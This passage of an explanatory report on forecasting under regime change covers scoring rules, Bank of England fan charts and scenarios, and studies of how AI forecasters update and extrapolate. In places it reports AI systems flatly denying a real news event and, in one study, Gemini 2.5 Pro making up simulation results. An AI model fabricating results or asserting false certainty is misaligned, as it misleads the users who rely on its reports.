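Making an 80% interval twice as wide as necessary is worse than making it half as wide. The correct interval scores 3.51, of which 2.56 is its width and 0.95 is expected penalties for misses. Doubling the width adds 2.56 and removes at most 0.95 in penalties, so the score rises by at least 1.61. The score rises by only 0.93 if the width is halved, because the width falls by 1.28 while penalties rise by 2.21. For a 95% interval, halving the width is worse than doubling it, because the penalty for each unit of a miss is four times as large.

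The logarithmic score, measured in nats, extends log loss to continuous outcomes by using probability density. Halving the standard deviation raises the average penalty by about 0.81 nats, while doubling it adds only 0.32, because a narrow forecast gives distant outcomes almost no density and the penalty has no upper limit. Gneiting and colleagues note that this makes the score sensitive to a few extreme outcomes, and they offer the continuous ranked probability score as a more robust alternative. It adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each possible threshold, and it penalises doubling the standard deviation about twice as much as halving it.

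So widening when in doubt is good advice under the logarithmic score but poor advice for an 80% interval. A forecaster who is unsure whether volatility has doubled can do better than assuming either the old or the doubled level by including both possibilities in the forecast. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1, its old value, or 2. Averaged over the two possibilities, the 80% interval that leaves 10% on each side extends 1.90 from the centre, compared with 1.28 for the old volatility and 2.56 for doubled volatility.

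### Mixing in a broad alternative

The same idea works for a whole distribution. Let $f$ be the probability that the usual forecast gives to an outcome and $g$ the probability under a broader alternative. The forecaster gives the alternative a weight $w$ and states

$$m = (1-w)f + wg$$

Since $wg$ can't be negative, $m$ is never less than $(1-w)f$. The logarithmic score can therefore get worse by at most $-\ln(1-w)$. With a weight of 10%, that limit is 0.105 nats.

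Mixing in the alternative forecast can reduce log loss by much more than it can increase it. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.1% under the usual forecast and 20% under the alternative. The mixed forecast gives it 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.09%. If the outcome happens, the mixed forecast's log loss is lower than the usual forecast's by $\ln(2.09/0.1)$, or about 3.04 nats.

Let $q$ be the frequency of such surprises, $c$ the cost of mixing on all other occasions and $s$ the saving when a surprise comes. Mixing breaks even when $qs = (1-q)c$, so

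$$q = \frac{c}{c+s} = \frac{0.105}{0.105+3.04} \approx 0.034$$

or about 1 in 30. Surprises have to be over thirty times as common as the usual forecast implies before a 10% weight is certain to pay. Smaller weights need less.

| Weight on the alternative | Largest cost, in nats | Saving after the surprise | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1 in 110 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.39 | 1 in 48 |
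| 10% | 0.11 | 3.04 | 1 in 30 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 3.93 | 1 in 15 |

The first 1% of weight gives more than a third of the saving that 10% does, at a tenth of the cost.

These break-even frequencies are cautious, because they assume that the alternative gives no probability at all to ordinary outcomes. If the question is simply whether the event will happen, the alternative gives "no" a probability of 80%. Mixing then costs only 0.02 nats when the event doesn't happen, and a 10% weight breaks even at about 1 in 150. (Under the Brier score it breaks even at 1 in 91.)

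In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, an "unfocused" forecaster gives half the weight to the correct distribution and half to one centred a standard deviation higher or lower, at random. This could worsen the score by up to 0.69 nats, but the average score worsened by only 0.12, from 1.41 to 1.53, because the two distributions overlap so much. The 90% intervals became 12% wider. Like the climatological forecaster's, these forecasts still passed the graphical check of calibration.

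The best weight for the alternative is the probability that it applies, which is hard to know when regime changes are rare. If the outcome makes clear which regime holds, a forecaster who uses 10% when the right figure is 2% loses 0.05 nats per forecast on average, compared with 0.08 for one who uses 2% when the right figure is 10%, so overestimating the weight is slightly better in this example.

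### Four ways to widen

Suppose the usual forecast for inflation is centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the forecaster fears a new regime centred on 5%. There are at least four ways to allow for it:

- widening the whole distribution evenly, with a standard deviation of 1.32
- giving it heavier tails, with an 18.5% weight on a distribution that has the same centre and three times the standard deviation
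- stretching only the upper side, by 42%
- stating a separate forecast for each regime, with a 10% weight on the one centred on 5%.

With these settings, all four options lose the same amount, 0.066 nats, if nothing changes. The table shows how many nats each option gains after each of three possible changes.

| Method | Mean rises to 5% | Mean falls to −1% | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
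| Even widening | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| Heavier tails | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.63 |
| Wider upper side | 2.34 | −0.19 | 0.31 |
| Separate forecast per regime | 2.73 | −0.11 | 0.35 |

Separate forecasts help the most if the forecaster has guessed the new regime correctly, but they do slightly worse than no adjustment if the change goes the other way. Heavier tails do better than widening the whole distribution evenly in all three cases, because they leave the middle almost unchanged. Heavier tails are a sensible default for someone who expects a change but doesn't know its direction.

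Even widening is still the right repair for a known rise in volatility. Stretching one side suits a forecaster whose misses have a known direction but who can't describe a second regime. (The next section covers AI forecasters' errors in the upper tail.)

Making a separate forecast for each regime also loses most of its value if the reader sees only the combined interval. The combined forecast in the last row has an 80% interval from 0.8% to 4.1%, which leaves out the new regime's most likely value of 5%. The forecaster therefore has to publish the forecast for each regime and the weights used to combine them.

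### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has tried several of these methods in public. Its fan charts surround a central forecast for inflation, growth or unemployment with probability bands. After the inflation surge, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), recommended abolishing the charts.

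At the time, the Bank based the width of each fan on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan and stretch one side of it. Bernanke accepted past errors as a defensible starting point, though they take no account of changes in the economy. But he found the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and so gave a false impression of precision. The committee also adjusted the charts for different variables without working out how they should relate to each other, although a greater risk of high inflation should affect the forecasts for growth and unemployment too. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts.

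Bernanke proposed publishing the record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks, and selected scenarios. A scenario gives the path of the economy under stated assumptions, such as persistently high energy prices. It can also show what happens if the committee is wrong about how the economy works, which the record of past errors can't show when the change is new. He also criticised building each forecast by making small changes to the last one, because this could make forecasters slower to recognise a structural change.

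The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations. By February 2026 it was publishing scenarios alongside a central projection. Then conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central projection. In the two milder scenarios, inflation rose to a little over 3.5% by the end of the year. In the third, it peaked at over 6% in early 2027.

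Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, argued in *Central reservations* (2026) that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution and that every scenario departs from some central case, published or not. He said of the uncertainty around that case, "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He suggested adding guidance on how probable the scenarios were.

Taylor also showed that the Bank published only three of the nine scenarios it could have built from its three paths for energy prices and three strengths for their knock-on effects on wages and other prices. In the published scenarios, both were mild, both moderate or both severe. Bank staff had used option prices to place the severe energy path at roughly the 95th percentile. That figure covers only energy prices, so it doesn't give the probability of the whole severe scenario.

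The April scenarios also show that a set of scenarios has no coverage rate, meaning no set probability that the outcome will fall within its range. The three scenarios differed in energy prices, household saving and knock-on effects, but all were too pessimistic about growth. By November, Bank staff expected the economy to grow by about 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter, over 1 percentage point more than in any of the scenarios.

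The November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its central projection puts inflation at 4.0% at the end of 2027, its "adverse inflation" scenario at 5.5% and its "weaker demand" scenario at 3.6%. It doesn't give a probability for any of the three. It still includes fan charts, more than two years after Bernanke recommended dropping them. Past forecast errors, excluding those from the pandemic, determine the charts' width, and the committee no longer skews them to show the balance of risks.

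This removes the arbitrary adjustments that Bernanke criticised. However, a reader who uses the fan chart to estimate the probability that inflation will exceed 5% gets a figure that does not reflect the current risks. The adverse scenario describes one of those risks but has no probability attached.

Assigning a probability to each path would connect the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the committee gave the central projection 60% and each scenario 20%. Expected inflation at the end of 2027 would be 4.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points from the differences between the three paths. If each path also had a typical error of 1.5 points, the combined standard deviation would be 1.64 points. Most of the uncertainty would then come from the error around each path, so a reader who treated the three lines as the full range would be badly overconfident.

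### When calibration removes the information

A forecast can also become uninformative without anyone deciding to widen it. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a case in which a fitted correction removed a language model's entire contribution.

The model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, read up to 25 news headlines a day and scored their importance for US stocks from 0 to 100. Mohanty wanted to know whether the scores improved forecasts of the next day's market risk. He tested two funds, SPY and QQQ, which track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, and forecast two things for each. One was the probability of an unusually large price move, and the other was the variance of the return. The baseline forecast already used the volatility implied by option prices. For large moves, the combined forecast was

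$$p = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_0) + a + bz\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{score}-50}{25}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability implied by option prices. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1 and an extra term for the news. Mohanty required $b$ to be between 0 and 5, on the reasoning that more important news should not reduce risk.

Mohanty fitted the four forecasts on 250 trading days in 2022, and all four values of $b$ were exactly zero, so each forecast was the same whether the model scored the day's news at 0 or 100. He had already paid for 856 scores from 2023 to 2026, none of which could affect the result. The scores ranged from 5 to 97, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

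The ban on negative values caused this. When Mohanty allowed them, all four fitted slopes were negative. This doesn't mean that important news calms markets, because option prices may already reflect the day's news by the close, and the model rated importance over one to five days rather than just the next day. The refitted forecasts did no better than the baseline on the later data. Mohanty also tried replacing the scores with a count of relevant headlines. The count improved the variance forecast for SPY, even after a correction for four comparisons, but clearly worsened two of the other three forecasts.

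A zero coefficient is right when an input is useless, but the original study couldn't show whether the scores were useless because the restriction excluded the best-fitting values. The fit also relied on a single year, and Mohanty acknowledges that another period might give a different result. A forecaster who refits a model on one unusual year likewise risks giving zero weight to an input that would help later.

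Mohanty proposes a check that needs no new outcomes. The forecaster holds the other inputs fixed, moves the input in question across its usual range, and records the largest change in the forecast, $D$. If $D$ is zero, the forecast does not depend on the input over that range. If $D$ is below a threshold chosen in advance, the effect is too small to be worth testing.

The refitted slopes show why a threshold is necessary. For large moves in SPY, $b$ was −0.005. On a day when the forecast would otherwise be 10%, raising the score from 4 to 98 changes the forecast by about 0.2 percentage points. For QQQ, $b$ was −0.094, and the same increase in the score changes the forecast by about 3 points. Both forecasts respond to the news, but only the QQQ forecast changes enough to matter. The check can't show whether a forecast changes in the right direction, because that requires comparing it with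 outcomes.

### Testing whether a forecast is still informative

The ten daily rain forecasts from the start of this report illustrate the other tests. It rained on three of the five days with an 80% forecast and on one of the five with a 20% forecast. The table compares those forecasts with a corrected version and with one that a nervous forecaster has shrunk almost to the 40% base rate.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Resolution | Relative sharpness | Cost to the user |
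|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.220 | 8% | 0.04 | 0.61 | £225 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.200 | 17% | 0.04 | 0.41 | £225 |
| 41% and 39% | 0.236 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 | £250 |
| 40% every day | 0.240 | 0% | 0 | 0 | £250 |

*Skill* is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of always stating the base rate. The shrunken forecast has almost none. After a regime change, the result depends heavily on which base rate the evaluator uses. In the wetter period that followed, it rained on eight days in ten and the original forecaster again scored 0.22. That is 31% better than always saying 40%, the old base rate, but 38% worse than always saying 80%, the new one. Nobody knew the new rate in advance, so a fair comparison uses a base rate the forecaster could have calculated at the time. For intervals, the evaluator can similarly compare the forecaster's interval scores with those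 of a fixed interval based on past outcomes.

Shrinking the forecast leaves its resolution at 0.04, because the two groups of days still receive different probabilities. A reader who takes 41% and 39% at face value loses information that someone with access to the record could recover by recalibrating.

Relative sharpness can show when widening has made forecasts uninformative. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, calculates it by dividing the standard deviation of the forecast probabilities by that of the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. A calibrated forecaster with this much resolution should score 0.41. The original forecasts score higher because they are overconfident, and the shrunken ones score almost zero. Some decline in sharpness is normal at longer range. *Radar Maxima* finds that forecasts issued at midday become less sharp as lead time increases.

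The last column depends on what the user does with the forecast. Suppose rain costs a user £100 on an unprotected day, and protection costs £25 a day. The user should buy protection whenever the probability of rain exceeds 25%. With the original forecasts, the user buys protection on five days and is unprotected on one wet day, for a total cost of £225. The corrected forecasts lead to the same decisions, so in this case the correction improves the score but saves no money. With the shrunken forecasts, the user buys protection every day, just as they would with the base rate alone.

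A user whose protection cost £40 might reach the opposite conclusion, because the threshold would be 40% and even forecasts of 41% and 39% would lead to different decisions. A forecaster with many users therefore needs to check a range of thresholds. An unbounded interval, which the adaptive methods described earlier can produce after a run of misses, is useless to all of them.

The Bank of England similarly calculates the interest rates that simple policy rules would imply in each of its scenarios. In November 2026, one model-based rule implied rates that were on average 0.7 percentage points higher in the adverse inflation scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower in the weaker demand scenario. The difference between scenarios therefore matters for the decision, although the committee still has to judge how likely each one is.

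## How AI forecasters respond when the world departs from their training data

An AI forecaster learns mostly from text written before its knowledge cutoff, so the world has always changed somewhat by the time anyone uses it. It can miss a change, or notice one and extend the new trend much too far. Neither failure is obvious from recent overall results, which put the best AI systems level with skilled human forecasters.

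### Where AI forecasters stand

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. As Epoch AI explains, nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer, so the models can't have seen them in training. When the institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

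It happened slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, built by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups are equally accurate. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

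The forecasting platform Metaculus has a fresher comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. In four seasons in 2024 and 2025, the team of leading bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0 against the professionals, where zero means equal performance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for the summer, neither of which is a statistically significant difference. Humans still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking. Tournament results are "more like exhibition results", according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but he now considers AI close to human performance, having argued a year earlier that it wasn't. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

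### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a regime change affects 5% of a benchmark's questions. One system has a Brier score of 0.08 on the ordinary questions and 0.30 on the affected ones, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Another scores 0.09 on the ordinary questions and 0.11 on the affected ones. Both score 0.091 overall, although only the second is useful after the change. Merging results from many dates, a practice that Thomas and colleagues criticise in benchmarks generally, hides the difference in the same way.

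Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copies the price will respond to a regime change as the market does, so its score is little evidence of how it would respond on its own.

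Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes forecasts made after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Futures markets swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI forecaster anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and chose the example itself. In another crisis, the market might recognise a real change before superforecasters do.

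*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems also did significantly worse on questions about what would happen under given conditions than on ordinary questions. Anyone preparing for a possible regime change needs such conditional forecasts, as the Bank of England does for its scenarios.

Instructions can also bias AI forecasters toward the old regime. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice in most years, and the bots receive recent news that could outweigh it. However, the prompt has stayed much the same since 2024, so the bots get the same advice even just after a regime change.

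Simulations can directly test how AI systems respond to changing conditions. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had language models manage a simulated company's finances for 132 months, during which conditions turned from good to bad. Most failures came between months 40 and 60. A human player had built up over $150 million in cash before the downturn, while most models stayed near their initial $15 million. Only Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, built a comparable reserve ($100 million) and survived. A large reserve might reflect general caution rather than a correct forecast of the downturn, so the result is better evidence of how well models prepare than of how well they predict.

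There is little comparable evidence from real forecasting tournaments. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under distribution shift among the problems future research needs to solve.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States carried out a large-scale strike on Venezuela and said it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). That morning, *Wired* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search engine Perplexity, why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results.

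According to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT answered a question about breaking news with "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation might have caused the confusion. Perplexity also rejected the question's premise. Claude searched the web and corrected itself.

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. Its training data could not have included reports of the raid, so their absence was not evidence that the raid hadn't happened. Given that data, ChatGPT could reasonably have called the raid unlikely, but it had no basis for flatly denying it.

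The cutoff is only part of the explanation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Searching is slow and expensive, and automated systems select which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used fewer resources to answer it.

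That response resembles the distrust described earlier, when someone takes a surprising message for a scam. It is especially harmful after a regime change, because the questions that most need a search are those that look absurd on old information. The question itself is also evidence. Suppose a model would give the event a probability of 1 in 1,000, but people are 500 times as likely to ask about such an event if it has happened. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to about 33%, so the model should check the claim before accepting or dismissing it.

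This was one event, tested on consumer chatbots. Systems built for forecasting usually search by default, so they should less often be unaware that something has happened. They still have to revise their probabilities by the right amount once they have the news. The next section covers when searching helps.

### Do models revise consistently with their own beliefs?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare a model's revisions with those implied by its own probabilities. In one example, someone is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and then mentions preferring "social observers". For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$,

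$$\text{expected update} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

$$\text{observed update} = \ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Imran and colleagues read all these probabilities from the model's predictions of the next words. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and preceding conversation. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't mean perfect updating. The slope of observed updates against expected ones measures how far the model moves, and a Bayesian's slope is also 1.

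The table shows the largest model tested in each of five families. The last column converts the slope into the factor by which the model multiplies the odds when the evidence should multiply them by 10.

| Model family | Parameters | Coherence coefficient | Slope | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 billion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
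| Pythia | 12.0 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 3.0 |

All the models underreacted. With the Qwen model's slope, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 91% would raise it to only 75%. Larger models were generally more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size.

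Noise in the expected updates flattens the slope, which could explain some of the shortfall but can't easily explain all of it. Even if such noise caused every departure from a straight line, correcting for it by dividing each slope in the table by the square of its correlation coefficient would give slopes of only 0.74 to 0.93.

Imran and colleagues also found that models updated less, relative to Bayes' rule, when the evidence was less probable. Participants in Saeed's experiment, described earlier, did the same with rare signals. This matters after a regime change because the first evidence is often improbable under the old regime. But Imran and colleagues tested only small models that had not been trained as assistants, so the size of the shortfall may be different in current AI forecasters.

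### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expected to move from 60% to 70%, they should already be at 70%. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to measure entrenchment, the tendency to revise in favour of an existing view. They fit

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

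where $b_{\text{before}}$ is the belief that the model expresses at the start of its answer and $b_{\text{after}}$ the one it reaches after reasoning, debate or new evidence. A second language model reads the text and rates these beliefs from 0 to 1. The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, and a positive score means entrenchment. For example, if beliefs average 50% and do not change on average, a score of 0.1 means that a model starting at 80% tends to finish at 83%, while one starting at 20% tends to finish at 17%.

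He and colleagues tested models on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions on academic papers. They found entrenchment across models, subjects and prompts, and report that it was especially likely with GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning and forecasting questions. Where the outcome was known, higher entrenchment scores went with worse Brier scores. So after a regime change, a model whose first impression comes from the old regime may become more committed to that impression as it reasons.

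A score near zero is weak evidence that a model updates well. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) notes that regressing a change on its own starting value can create artificial patterns. If the rating of the initial belief is too high by chance, the next revision will look too low. If such errors make up 20% of the variance in the initial ratings, a model with no entrenchment would score −0.2, and one with a true score of 0.25 would score zero. These errors make entrenchment harder to detect, so they can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores.

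### Reasoning and code make the arithmetic reliable

More recent models do much better when they can calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models could do Bayesian updates in a conversation. In one task, ProteinWorld, a model had to identify which of eight fictional proteins it was studying. It received the initial probabilities, an exact description of how each protein would behave in each experiment, and the results of up to six experiments.

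Filbry and colleagues measured the difference between the correct distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. It penalises ruling out a possibility too soon. If the correct probabilities are 90% and 10%, answering 99% and 1% gives a divergence of 0.14, and answering 99.9% and 0.1% gives 0.37.

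Without reasoning, every model soon diverged from the correct answer. By the end, each gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian choosing its own experiments would have. With reasoning, the divergence stayed close to zero on the simpler version of the task, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian throughout. On a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the problem but either made up simulation results or used crude approximations. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian.

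They also checked whether probabilities for related events were consistent. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1 whatever happens. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule tested in more than half of the cases. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, violations fell to 3 of 30 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case for Gemma.

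After a possible regime change, an AI forecaster that answers questions about growth, unemployment and tax revenue in separate conversations may assume a recession in one and not in another. Asking all three questions together, or giving the forecaster the same probability of a recession each time, should make the answers more consistent.

As in the urn experiments, though, the model had exact information about the strength of each piece of evidence. After a regime change, a model may calculate correctly but start from the wrong assumptions.

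### More capable models and broken trends

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake, recognising a trend but giving too little weight to the chance that it will end. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast distribution, and the paper scored these with the continuous ranked probability score described earlier.

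For their main experiment, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. New infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission and cases fell. The AI models saw 60 steps of the growth phase as unlabelled numbers and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The researchers then ranked the models by accuracy and by general capability, measured by an index of benchmark results. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.62 (95% confidence interval −0.83 to −0.26), so more capable models tended to make worse forecasts.

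They repeated the test with series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. This time more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The reversal therefore requires accelerating growth before the drop, not just the drop itself, because a small difference in the estimated growth rate becomes an enormous difference in the forecast over a long period.

The same pattern appeared in real data. The table shows the correlation between capability and accuracy when models saw only numbers, and how it changed when Merrill and colleagues told the models what the numbers described. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

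| Data | Numbers only | Change with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | +0.42 |

(The sets of models differed slightly between the two columns, so the figures don't add exactly.)

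For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date reversed the pattern, so that more capable models did better. These models may have remembered how the pandemic developed, which would not help with a new disease. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

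A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" had little effect on forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation, although it helped with house prices. Telling a model to consider a regime change is therefore not a reliable fix.

Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion or 405 billion parameters and with or without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Greater size and assistant training both made long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. Assistant training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much in series that grew steadily without a crash.

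### The trouble is in the upper tail

Breaking the score down by percentile shows where accuracy is lost. Merrill and colleagues used the pinball loss. For a stated percentile $q$ at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

At the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high.

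They applied it to measles and to a test based on the strategy game Freeciv, in which models forecast quantities such as an empire's population or treasury. In the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. For measles, it fell from +0.63 at two weeks ahead to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation at the 10th percentile changed much less. More capable models raised the top of their forecast range to follow the growth but left the bottom unchanged.

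A high upper limit can be reasonable. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a day, and that number doubles every week. If the trend continued for ten weeks, there would be 1,024,000 cases a day. A bold forecaster gives that as the 90th percentile, and a cautious one gives 5,000.

| Cases after ten weeks | Loss for the bold forecaster | Loss for the cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 500, because the epidemic ended | 102,350 | 450 |
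| 1,024,000, because growth continued | 0 | 917,100 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the bold forecast has the lower expected loss whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing. In the simulated epidemics, growth always ended, so models scored worse for allowing for continued growth, even when that was reasonable given the data they had. Merrill and colleagues also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend had broken. They acknowledge that these data therefore can't show how often models fail in practice.

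The measles and Freeciv results are better evidence on that point, because Merrill and colleagues did not select cases by whether growth ended. The measles data cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 combinations of state and season. More capable models did better on measles forecasts two weeks ahead, where the correlation between capability and performance was +0.64. The correlation crossed zero at around eight weeks and was −0.41 at 20 weeks. It was −0.42 for the longest-range Freeciv forecasts.

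Both findings are statistically fairly weak, with confidence intervals that end at −0.03 and −0.02. When Merrill and colleagues added a sentence saying that the measles series described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks rose to −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters usually know what they are forecasting, so the problem is probably smaller in normal use than with unlabelled numbers. Influenza showed no reversal, which Merrill and colleagues attribute to its less explosive growth.

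Reasoning may not solve the problem. The tests on epidemics, house prices and prices in hyperinflations kept reasoning to a minimum, but in Freeciv the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned by default, at −0.56. This is consistent with the ProteinWorld results, where reasoning helped because the model knew the probability of every possible result. A model can't tell from a series of growing numbers how likely the growth is to stop.

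### Why a single threshold misses it

ForecastBench and similar benchmarks have mostly used yes-or-no questions. On such questions about the same Freeciv games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. Merrill and colleagues also converted the percentile forecasts for the four quantities most prone to decline into probabilities of crossing a single threshold. The correlation was still positive, at +0.50, so the question format wasn't the reason more capable models did better. When the same forecasts were scored over the whole distribution, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.50.

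In the epidemic example, suppose the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases a day after ten weeks, and the outcome is 500. Two forecasters who both say 30% get the same Brier score of 0.09 on this yes-or-no question, even though the first gives no chance to more than 2,000 cases and the second gives a 20% chance to more than 500,000.

The continuous score adds up the squared errors at every threshold. Between 1,000 and 2,000 cases, the first forecaster's error adds at most 0.09 × 1,000, or 90. The second forecaster gives at least a 20% chance of exceeding every threshold up to 500,000, which adds at least 0.04 × 499,000, or about 20,000, a difference that would matter to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

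Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole distribution or asking about several high thresholds. Their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Metaculus already asks for numerical distributions. In spring 2026, bots scored 3.5 points better than professionals on those questions, although they did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. The numerical result is reassuring about ordinary forecasts, but it comes from only 21 questions, and Metaculus didn't choose them to test what happens when a rapid growth trend breaks.

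A user can make a similar check without a benchmark by asking for the 90th percentile at several dates and comparing it with a simple continuation of the trend. If the two stay close over a long period, the forecast implies about a 10% chance that growth will exceed the trend. The user can then ask what would have to remain true for that to happen.

### Extrapolation bias and fine-tuning

Language models also extrapolate too much from series that don't grow exponentially. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested Qwen3-32B on artificial series in which

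$$x_{t+1} = \mu + \rho x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

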